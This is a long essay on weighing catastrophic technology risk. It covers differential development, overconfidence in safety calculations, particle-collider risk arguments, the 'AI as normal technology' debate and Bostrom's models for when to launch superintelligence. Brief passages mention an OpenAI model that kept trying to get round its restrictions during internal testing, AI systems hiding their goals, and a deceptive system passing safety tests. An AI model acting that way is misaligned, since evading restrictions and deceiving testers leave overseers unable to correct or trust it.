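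Inventing a defence first may not be enough. In computer security, the protection arrived decades before the danger it might have prevented, and people still did not install it. Peterson and colleagues say that computer scientists have known most of the techniques for building largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. The industry instead built an economy worth trillions of dollars on insecure foundations, and hardly anyone wants to pay to rebuild it. They suggest growing secure systems alongside the old ones until people can switch, as personal computers grew up alongside mainframes. They compare this with building codes that make owners reinforce a building against earthquakes when they renovate it.

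Because defences can fail, another safeguard is to catch attackers before they strike. Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons work partly by satellite, but a biological weapon may need only a small laboratory and a few people. Finding every such laboratory would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state does. A proposed alternative is a decentralised network of automatic monitors that would reveal nothing to any human unless someone crossed a line agreed in advance.

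The US National Security Agency tried something similar with a system called ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it. So it is possible to design monitoring that respects privacy, but hard to ensure that whoever runs it keeps the safeguards. The proposed design is open and decentralised partly for this reason, and its proponents concede that it would be difficult to build.

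### When the same work helps both sides

Differential technological development requires someone to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. This is easy for air filters but hard for most science. A researcher who studies how a virus evades vaccines may help make a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine but also helped produce nuclear weapons, and he thinks people could not have had one without the other.

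Defence can also cost far more than attack. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, but Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. The spending may well have been worthwhile, since the losses would otherwise have been much larger. But people have had thousands of years to learn to live with fire, and they might have very little time to adapt to a new weapon.

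Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies this problem to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Alignment looks like a model protective technology. Nielsen thinks much of it may increase the danger, for these reasons:

1. A superintelligence would greatly speed up science, and might find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easy way to kill most or all of humanity.
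2. An aligned system might refuse to share the recipe, but other people could build or modify a system that would share it.
3. Meanwhile, alignment makes AI more attractive to customers and governments, which brings in money and speeds up the whole field.

For the second step, he cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and others, who spent only a few hundred dollars further training a freely available model and made it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. For the third, he gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and developers train it to give answers that score well. Paul Christiano, a researcher concerned about the dangers of AI, developed the method from the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT much politer than earlier chatbots. This helped make ChatGPT a huge success, which in turn helped start a race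 to build superintelligence.

Nielsen described alignment as a subsidiary goal, as strong arms are for a swimmer, in reply to some readers who thought he was saying that nobody should align AI. A swimmer with weak arms should strengthen them, but one who only lifts weights will not reach the Olympics. On this view, safety depends on an AI system's surroundings as well as the system itself.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raised a better objection. If a single superintelligence is going to gain control of the world, whether it is aligned matters more than anything else. Nielsen answers that companies will always pay for plenty of alignment work, so one more researcher would do more good elsewhere. This is persuasive for work that makes a chatbot pleasant to use, because customers notice that, but less persuasive for work on whether a system is hiding its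 goals. A system that hides its goals successfully may sell just as well as an honest one, so companies may pay for too little of that work.

If companies would soon have found some way to make chatbots polite anyway, as a defender of alignment research might also argue, then the researchers neither sped up the race much nor added much safety.

The disagreement depends partly on which danger is greater. Someone who mainly fears an AI escaping human control will count alignment work as protection, while someone who mainly fears what people could do with an obedient AI may count it as acceleration. People have to agree on which dangers they are protecting against before they can put technologies in a safer order.

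### Who could enforce an order

One willing funder is enough to speed up a protective technology. A government can buy air filters or pay for vaccine research without anyone else's consent. Slowing a dangerous technology is much harder, because one developer who refuses to wait can change the order in which the technologies arrive.

Scientists sometimes stop dangerous research themselves. Nielsen describes mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them and that they could spread through the living world. Researchers had been working towards parts of such organisms out of curiosity, but in 2024 many of them helped publish a warning in the journal *Science* and gave up the work. They could do this fairly easily because hardly anyone stood to make money from mirror bacteria,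 whereas AI companies would have to give up a great deal more.

For AI, Buterin's 2025 essay suggests designing large-scale computing hardware to run only with weekly approval from several international bodies. By withholding approval, those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, which would give defenders time to catch up. Buterin wanted the approval to cover all the machines or none, so that nobody could use it to favour a friend. This is a sensible protection against abuse, but it makes the scheme a poor tool for getting protective technologies developed first, because a pause would also stop large AI systems that were designing vaccines.

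In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, Yudkowsky doubted that any law he could reasonably make would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. He said he would still be working to an unknown deadline. His doubt is less justified as long as the most capable systems depend on specialised chips that governments can control.

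Enforcers would also face developers who sincerely believed they were building the protective technology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI and evade any regulations that passed, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He thought he was saving humanity from nanotechnology, so he would have seen a regulator who tried to slow him down as helping to destroy it.

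## How far confident claims of safety or danger can be trusted

Yudkowsky was willing to evade regulators in 1999 because he trusted a forecast that turned out to be wrong. A developer who is sure that a machine is safe may be just as mistaken. Psychologists have measured how often people are wrong when they feel sure, and a few times scientists have tried to work out whether something they were about to do would kill everyone.

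### How often people are wrong when they feel sure

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a series of experiments on extreme confidence in 1977 as "Knowing with Certainty". They asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how likely they were to be right. People who gave odds of 100,000 to one should have been wrong about once in 100,000 answers, but they were wrong about 15% of the time. People who gave odds of a million to one were wrong about 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times as often as they claimed. Participants also trusted their odds enough to bet money on them.

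Quizzes probably exaggerate how overconfident people are. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, general-knowledge questions seem to produce relatively high overconfidence, while expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service show little or none. All these experts regularly find out whether they were right. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts she can check whether it rains on about 10% of the days she gives that chance.

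The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his co-authors proposed conditions under which overconfidence appears, disappears or reverses. One of these is how experimenters choose their questions. Someone who knows little about two German cities might guess that the one with a famous football team is larger. This works for most pairs of cities, but an experimenter who prefers surprising answers will pick the exceptions, which makes people who reason sensibly look overconfident.

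The 5% figure is not an estimate of how often engineers are wrong when they claim a million to one, because a bridge engineer can draw on thousands of earlier bridges and her colleagues check her calculations. But whoever judges the first AGI will be worse off than the weather forecaster, because nobody will have seen one before, and a bad enough mistake would leave no chance to learn from it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that people are most overconfident about the hardest questions, and predicting what a machine more intelligent than its designers would do is harder than answering a general-knowledge question such as what absinthe is.

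Extreme odds are sometimes justified. Someone who knows how many lottery tickets there are and how the draw works can reasonably say that a ticket has less than a one in a million chance of winning. Without that kind of knowledge, a one in a million chance of being wrong is a remarkable claim. It implies that the person could make a million predictions of similar difficulty and get only one wrong. Making that many predictions would take nearly six years at one a minute, eight hours a day, every day.

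A very low estimate of the total risk also has to cover every route to disaster. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will make plagues much easier to design, and a 1% chance that, if it does, someone will kill everyone with one. That route alone has a chance of one in 10,000, so she can't consistently say the total risk from AI is one in a million.

Expert knowledge does not always prevent bad predictions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903. Such stories suggest that knowing a field well is not enough to justify odds of a million to one. They don't show that sceptics are usually wrong, because people enjoy these stories and forget the many machines that experts rightly said would not work.

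### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A developer might reply that she relies on a calculation and not on how sure she feels. But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. To allow for a flaw, they use a standard formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

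X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an expert calculates that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Her argument looks very solid, so a reader puts the chance that it is flawed at one in 1,000. The reader also puts the chance of disaster, if the argument is flawed, at one in 1,000.

- If the argument is sound, it contributes 0.999 × one in a billion, or almost exactly one in a billion.
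- If the argument is flawed, it contributes one in 1,000 × one in 1,000, or one in a million.

The total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from eight to about 8,000. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the chance that the expert is wrong, so refining her calculation to one in a trillion would barely reduce the total.

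The formula makes little difference to estimates of larger risks. If an expert puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, a small allowance for error might raise it to 10.001%, and nobody would act differently.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would need retracting if papers in all journals got as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. Journals don't retract every flawed paper, so the true rate of serious mistakes is probably higher. Hospital staff, who know that a slip could kill someone, get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. Physicists assessing a risk to the planet have more time to check, but it would be surprising if they were thousands of times more reliable.

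Some mistakes are in the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Others are in the theory. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside. Rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error. Scientists can also have the right theory but apply it to a model that is too simple.

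When the stated risk is one in a billion, doubt about the argument behind it can raise the estimate far more than lower it, because the figure is already close to zero. Ord and colleagues consider whether their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the expert's one in a billion at face value, the estimate still comes to about one in ten million.

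But the method's answer depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which hardly anyone knows how to estimate. That chance can be small, since a mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe does not make the bridge likely to fall. In the example, if the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be only two in a billion, and the expert would have been nearly right. So the formula gives a good reason to distrust a claim of one in a billion, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate to replace that claim.

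### Scientists who judged a risk to everyone

The physicists who considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere got the right answer. Hans Bethe and others calculated during the war that burning nitrogen would lose energy faster than it produced it, so the reaction would die out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument in "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, after the United States had exploded several atomic bombs. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed more work.

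The three-in-a-million chance that Joy reported comes from a rather weak source, a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the wartime project. In her account, Compton would have stopped if the risk had exceeded three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Bethe later insisted that the reaction had never been possible. This precise-sounding figure for the risk of ending the world may therefore have been an administrator's rule of thumb or a misunderstanding.

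In 1954, American weapons designers got a related calculation badly wrong. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands, to yield four to eight megatons, but it yielded 15. As Ord and colleagues explain, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out what would happen to lithium-7, an ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were capable and knew that the stakes were high. If the physicists of 1945 had made a similar mistake about nitrogen, it could have killed everyone.

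The question arose again before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, near New York. Some people feared that it might produce a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. The main reply was that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions on the Moon, which has survived them. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be travelling very fast, which might make it less dangerous than a slow one made in a collider. Arnon Dar and his colleagues therefore considered strangelets made in deep space, which would slow down and end up inside new stars. If these were dangerous, stars would blow up more often than astronomers observe. On this basis, they put the risk below two in a billion for each year the collider ran.

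Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued in 2004 that the upper limit of two in a billion a year was much less reassuring than it sounded. Over ten years, the limit is two in 100 million, which with six billion people then alive means an expected death toll of up to 120. He calculated that a standard as strict as existing radiation policy would require a risk of no more than about one in a million billion a year, even ignoring future generations. He also found that different versions of the analysis misstated the probabilities. Kent objected to people presenting the limit as good enough by itself. He did not claim that the collider was dangerous, and physicists had theoretical reasons to think that the real risk was far below the limit.

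The analysis had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument that experts had missed. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that planets are safe, because even if most planets were destroyed, everyone discussing the matter would be living on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using estimates of when planets formed, since people in a very dangerous universe would expect to live on a planet that formed unusually early. The corrected risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the earlier estimate. This supports Ord and colleagues' view that flaws are common, and also the objection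 that a flawed safety argument may still have a true conclusion.

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, had a better safety argument. Some people feared that it would create black holes. In a 2008 review, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any such black holes would evaporate almost immediately. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge. In that case, cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that the Earth would have stopped, and the Earth would not have survived if they were dangerous. If the black holes lasted and lost their charge, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

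All three parts would have to be wrong for the collider to be dangerous. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. The parts are not completely independent, because physicists use some of the same ideas in each, but together they are still much stronger than any one alone.

In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is the chance of winning a lottery with 100 million tickets five times in a row. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that when a stated probability is this small, the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

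Ord and colleagues wanted further analysis before anyone relied on the review. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 deaths on average and that the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought assuming this without a substantial argument would be overly bold. Their judgment seems a little harsh, because even if the review contained a mistake, a disaster would require the collider to produce black holes that last, lose their charge and grow quickly. Physicists would have to be wrong about several things, each in a way that made disaster more likely. The collider has since run for years without harm, though nobody would have survived to report the disaster if it had happened.

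No developer has an argument of this quality for AGI. Suppose a company submits a safety case that puts the chance of extinction at one in a million. The reviewers think there is a 10% chance that the case is flawed, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is. The estimated risk is then about one in 1,000, or eight million deaths on average. Revising the company's figure to one in a billion would barely change this estimate. A second argument that would still hold if the first one failed would lower it much more.

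### Warnings without statistics

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the space shuttle Challenger to argue that developers can't ignore a risk just because they can't calculate it. The night before the launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working. They had no large statistical trials to draw on. The launch went ahead, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died. Decision makers often have only rough, disputed probabilities from experts' judgement, and they have to use these when doing nothing is also a choice.

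This makes possible Pascal's mugging, a relative of Pascal's wager in which someone gets his way by threatening an enormous but very improbable harm. Like Goertzel's critics on LessWrong, *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But that reply helps only if the claims are well founded, because someone who invents a danger can just as easily say 10% as one in a billion. A warning from an engineer who has examined the seals deserves more weight than one from a stranger, whatever numbers they give.

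### Doubts about claims of danger

Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, criticised what he called "superlative" talk about technology, by which he meant exaggerating real research into claims of immortality or an end to scarcity. A commenter on his blog post *The Superlative Summary* (2007), signing as Utilitarian, listed ten claims that Carrico seemed to be making. One was that enthusiasts gave too little weight to mainstream scientists' doubts. Another was that some enthusiasts, including Goertzel, had been badly wrong for years about how soon world-changing technologies would arrive. A third was that people who expected a superintelligence soon resembled a religious cult.

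Utilitarian accepted the complaint about forecasts. Goertzel's record weakens his more recent predictions, though poor guesses about dates are little evidence about whether the technology would be dangerous. On religion, Utilitarian answered that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons, so critics still have to examine whether the thing works.

Another commenter, jimf, called the forecasts behind existential risk "extremely, extremely dubious". Utilitarian asked for a number. In reply, jimf objected that a number would give a false sense of precision, then described an AI enthusiast who claimed to have nearly destroyed the world the previous Christmas by trying to program an AI alone. The chance that an amateur would do this by accident, jimf wrote, was "a fat zero". Utilitarian agreed that the chance was close to zero, but thought it more likely that research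 on the dangers of AI would help a later company or army take precautions.

The story is good evidence that some people in the movement had lost their sense of proportion, but it is weak evidence about AI in general, because people can worry about a company with thousands of engineers without believing in the Christmas AI. Anyone who objects to false precision should also be wary of putting the risk at zero, since no estimate is more precise or confident.

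jimf also quoted the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who said that if a mistake would be utterly disastrous, people should act only on what is probably true. Russell was thinking of people who burned heretics. jimf used the principle against those who would make large sacrifices to prevent an unlikely catastrophe. However, it works at least as well against a developer of AGI, whose mistake might also be utterly disastrous. Utilitarian objected that the principle would rule out most political action, since any one person's efforts will probably change nothing.

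John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid had made a different objection to Joy in 2000, in "A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists". They accused him of tunnel vision for following each technology to its worst result and leaving out what governments, companies and the public would do along the way. Their best example was genetically modified food, which had recently looked unstoppable until protesters and wary customers slowed it down.

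Brown and Duguid were right that a forecast can fail because people respond to it, which makes failed warnings hard to interpret. If someone predicts that a dam will burst and the owners then repair it, the prediction was false but useful. Joy wanted this kind of response, so he and his critics disagreed less than they seemed to. Brown and Duguid's argument is much weaker for a disaster that happens too fast for anyone to protest, and it gives no reason to expect a response if everyone assumes that somebody else will act.

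### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes a fuller case against predictions of sudden catastrophe. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

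They argue that a technology does good or harm when people use it, and that a new ability in a laboratory takes a long time to change society. A company has to turn the ability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws may have to change. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the disadvantages of not modernising are obvious.

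On this view, many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep AI under control without a scientific breakthrough and without first giving it the right values. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to adapt quickly to unforeseen harms, rather than rely on predictions.

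The argument is strong for anything that depends on large organisations, such as mass unemployment. It is weaker for misuse, because a terrorist with a capable model doesn't have to wait for large organisations to change their procedures. Some of the danger also begins before general use. The OpenAI model that kept trying to get round its restrictions did so while the company was still testing it internally.

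The AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario has superhuman AI arriving within a few years, objects to the whole approach. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that claims about what it can't do no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would leave the outside limits in place. They wrote in September 2025 that researchers were nowhere close to it, though a year of progress could have made that out of date. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement. The main disagreement is over whether rules and institutions could hold back a system much more capable than the people who run them, and the slow adoption of today's chatbots is little evidence either way.

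Narayanan and Kapoor have at least made predictions that experiments could refute. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, doubts the forecasting prediction. He argues that evolution did not select people for forecasting skill, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people's abilities come from their tools as well as their brains, and that forecasters can use AI too. But this makes the prediction harder to test, because if a person with an AI forecasts as well as the AI alone, the person may be contributing nothing.

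Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI 2027 writers, published an essay in 2021 about what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One essay is weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, we should trust forecasts of what AI will be able to do more than forecasts of its effects, and a prediction of extinction depends on both kinds of forecast.

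A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it objects that they conclude too quickly from gradual effects that AI is like earlier technologies, since the effects might be gradual only at first. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* suggests that the disagreement is partly about the word "normal", which is an odd description of AI if it will take over much of human work within a few decades, however smoothly that happens.

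### Why uncertainty favours neither side

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody can predict the effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He called existential risk from AI one distant possibility among many and concluded that "we should take the plunge". Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that having no idea what will happen is not a reason to expect it to be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he wrote, nobody would know what it would do, and people would be right to worry.

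History does not settle how likely AGI is to kill everyone, because the estimate depends on which precedent we choose. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none killed everyone, which suggests a risk close to zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen occasions on which a species in the human family gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says the new species wiped out the old one each time, which suggests a risk close to 100%. Both comparisons are poor, because earlier inventions could not act by themselves and the more intelligent species were not designed to be helpful.

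We can't estimate the danger by counting possible outcomes either, because the outcomes aren't equally likely and anyone can lengthen the list. The aliens might be traders, missionaries or scientists, or might have died long ago. If someone listed a hundred such possibilities and the aliens killed everyone in only one of them, that wouldn't make the chance 1%.

Uncertainty gives no better support to people who expect doom. Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. That can't be a general rule for AI, which might kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little. At most one of these can happen, so they can't all have a 50% chance. Alexander himself put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, and he needs arguments about AI to support that figure, just as Cowen needs them to support a low one.

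Cowen's best point is that destruction is easier to imagine than the many adjustments that might prevent it, so people who think about the subject for a long time may talk themselves into pessimism. He mocks nine-part arguments for doom. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, given the steps before it, the whole argument has only a 39% chance. At 80% per step, the chance falls to 13%. However, people can make the opposite mistake if they reject one such argument and forget that the same disaster could happen in other ways.

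Ord and colleagues' formula also applies to claims of danger, where it lowers the estimate. Suppose an argument that AGI would kill everyone gives a probability of 99% if it is sound. A sceptical reader who thinks it has a 10% chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 5% if it isn't, gets a total of about 14%. If she puts the risk at 0.1% when the argument is unsound, her total is still about 10%. To get down to one in a million, she would have to be almost certain that the argument is unsound, and people who feel almost certain are often mistaken.

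Better evidence could move her further in either direction. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a theory of disasters correctly predicts the smaller and more common ones, and having other people repeat the calculations independently. They also suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work in turn. This would help counter people's tendency to find a project safe if they want it to go ahead and dangerous if they want to stop it. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their project for testing AI systems into an early warning of abilities that could transform particular fields. They complain that the two camps can't agree on how fast people are adopting AI now, which should be much easier to establish than whether AI will kill people.

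People still have to decide whether to wait, based on the evidence available. Even if a reader cuts her estimate of the chance of extinction from 99% to 14%, a 14% chance still means more than a billion deaths on average. Whether that justifies waiting depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk and how many people would die in the meantime.

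## What delay costs and what risk costs

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, most of them from disease. If AGI or genetic medicine could end most disease, each year of delay would mean deaths that the technology could have prevented. Goertzel gave this as one reason for not waiting, and Andreessen called delay a form of murder for the same reason.

The argument is sound for most genetic medicine, which puts only the patient at risk. AGI is a harder case because developing it might kill everyone, including the people it was supposed to save.

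### A sum for people now alive

Suppose that AGI would prevent every death if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Waiting a year costs the lives of 0.73% of the people now alive and leaves 99.27% to benefit. On average, waiting saves more of them if:

(1 − new risk) × 0.9927 > 1 − old risk

If the risk is 20% today, waiting a year is worthwhile if safety research lowers it to below about 19.4%, a drop of only about 0.6 percentage points. Waiting ten years is worthwhile if the risk falls below about 14%.

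Waiting is much harder to justify when the risk is already small. If the risk is 1%, a year's delay saves lives overall only if it brings the risk below 0.27%. If the risk is under 0.73%, a year's delay can't save lives overall, because even removing the risk completely would save fewer people than would die because of the delay. A developer who is 99.999% sure of avoiding extinction still accepts 80,000 expected deaths by going ahead, but a year's delay would lead to 60 million. By this calculation she should go ahead if her figure is right, but people who claim to be that sure are often wrong.

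The sum is crude, and correcting it can favour either side:

- It counts deaths and ignores years of life. If AGI cured diseases but did not stop ageing, an 85-year-old who died during the wait would lose a few years, while a child who died in an extinction would lose seventy. Counting years would then favour waiting. If AGI stopped ageing, both would lose centuries.
- AGI might prevent only some deaths. If it prevented half of them, the risk would have to fall only to about 19.7%.
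- Life after AGI might be much better than life now, which favours speed.
- People may care less about benefits in the distant future. This usually favours waiting, because the centuries they might gain count for less.
- The delay might bring no extra safety. If there is a 50% chance that a year's research achieves nothing, it has to remove about 1.2 percentage points when it does work.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

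The sum also leaves out future generations. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that its roughly ten trillion stars could each support ten billion people on average. On those figures, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, or about 10²⁹ if people could live as simulated minds on computers.

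Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want as many happy lives as possible should put safety before speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources stay usable for one billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He therefore reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion.

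That conclusion is hard to accept in full. It implies that people should let 60 million die to reduce risk by an amount that would save, on average, eight of those now alive. Someone can avoid the conclusion by denying that failing to create a happy person is as bad as letting one die. Nobody can estimate the risk from AGI accurately enough to tell whether a year's research has changed it by one in a billion.

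Waiting may also be dangerous for the species, since something else could end humanity in the meantime. We can account for this by replacing the death rate in the earlier calculation with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance is 0.1%, waiting a year is worthwhile if the risk from AGI falls from 20% to below 19.92%. That reduction is small, but far larger than one in a billion. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks, which is worrying if such people run the AI companies.

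Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a utilitarian who cared only about existing people would have to balance the danger of extinction against the danger that those people would die of old age first, and should therefore put more weight on speed.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Bostrom (2026) worked out that case in detail 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades if nothing changes. He counts only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work.

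His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's annual chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%.

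The choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. The best waiting time, *t*, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk if developers launch today, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch at once. His formula gives these waiting times:

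| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If a 20% risk falls by 10% a year, it is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research is neither very slow nor very fast. If research is very slow, waiting often achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

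These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom assumes that people have the same chance of dying every year and live another 40 years on average, which gives a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. At that rate, 205 million people would die in the first year. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people die late in life. If we put the real rate of 0.73% into his formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from eight months to nearly twelve years. The true wait would be slightly shorter, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged. The 97% limit does not change, but the case for launching within months becomes much weaker.

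Bostrom also tests the effect of discounting future years by 3% a year. This generally lengthens the wait, unless life after AGI would be so much better that people become impatient for it. He also accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Risk aversion favors more caution, but at the level he takes from health economics research, it does not make the waits dramatically longer.

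### Fast at first, slow at the end

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. In the model, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. He sums up the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": it is often best to pause for between a few months and a few years after AGI becomes possible, and in some cases it is also best to reach that point quickly.

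The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that there will be a burst of progress. Researchers might learn a great deal from a real AGI, or they might find that it is good at hiding its faults. A version of the model with safety tests has a similar weakness. It assumes that a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time. A system that deceived its testers would pass much more often, and its developers would launch it too early.

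Medical progress without AGI could also weaken the case for hurrying AGI, for example if genetic medicine slowed ageing. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for AGI at a lower risk of dying than they would now face over ten years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but a good chance of one within a couple of decades would be a strong reason to wait.

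The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours launching sooner. Bostrom disputes the objection that people who have reached seventy have had a full life, arguing that old age is unappealing mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AGI might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

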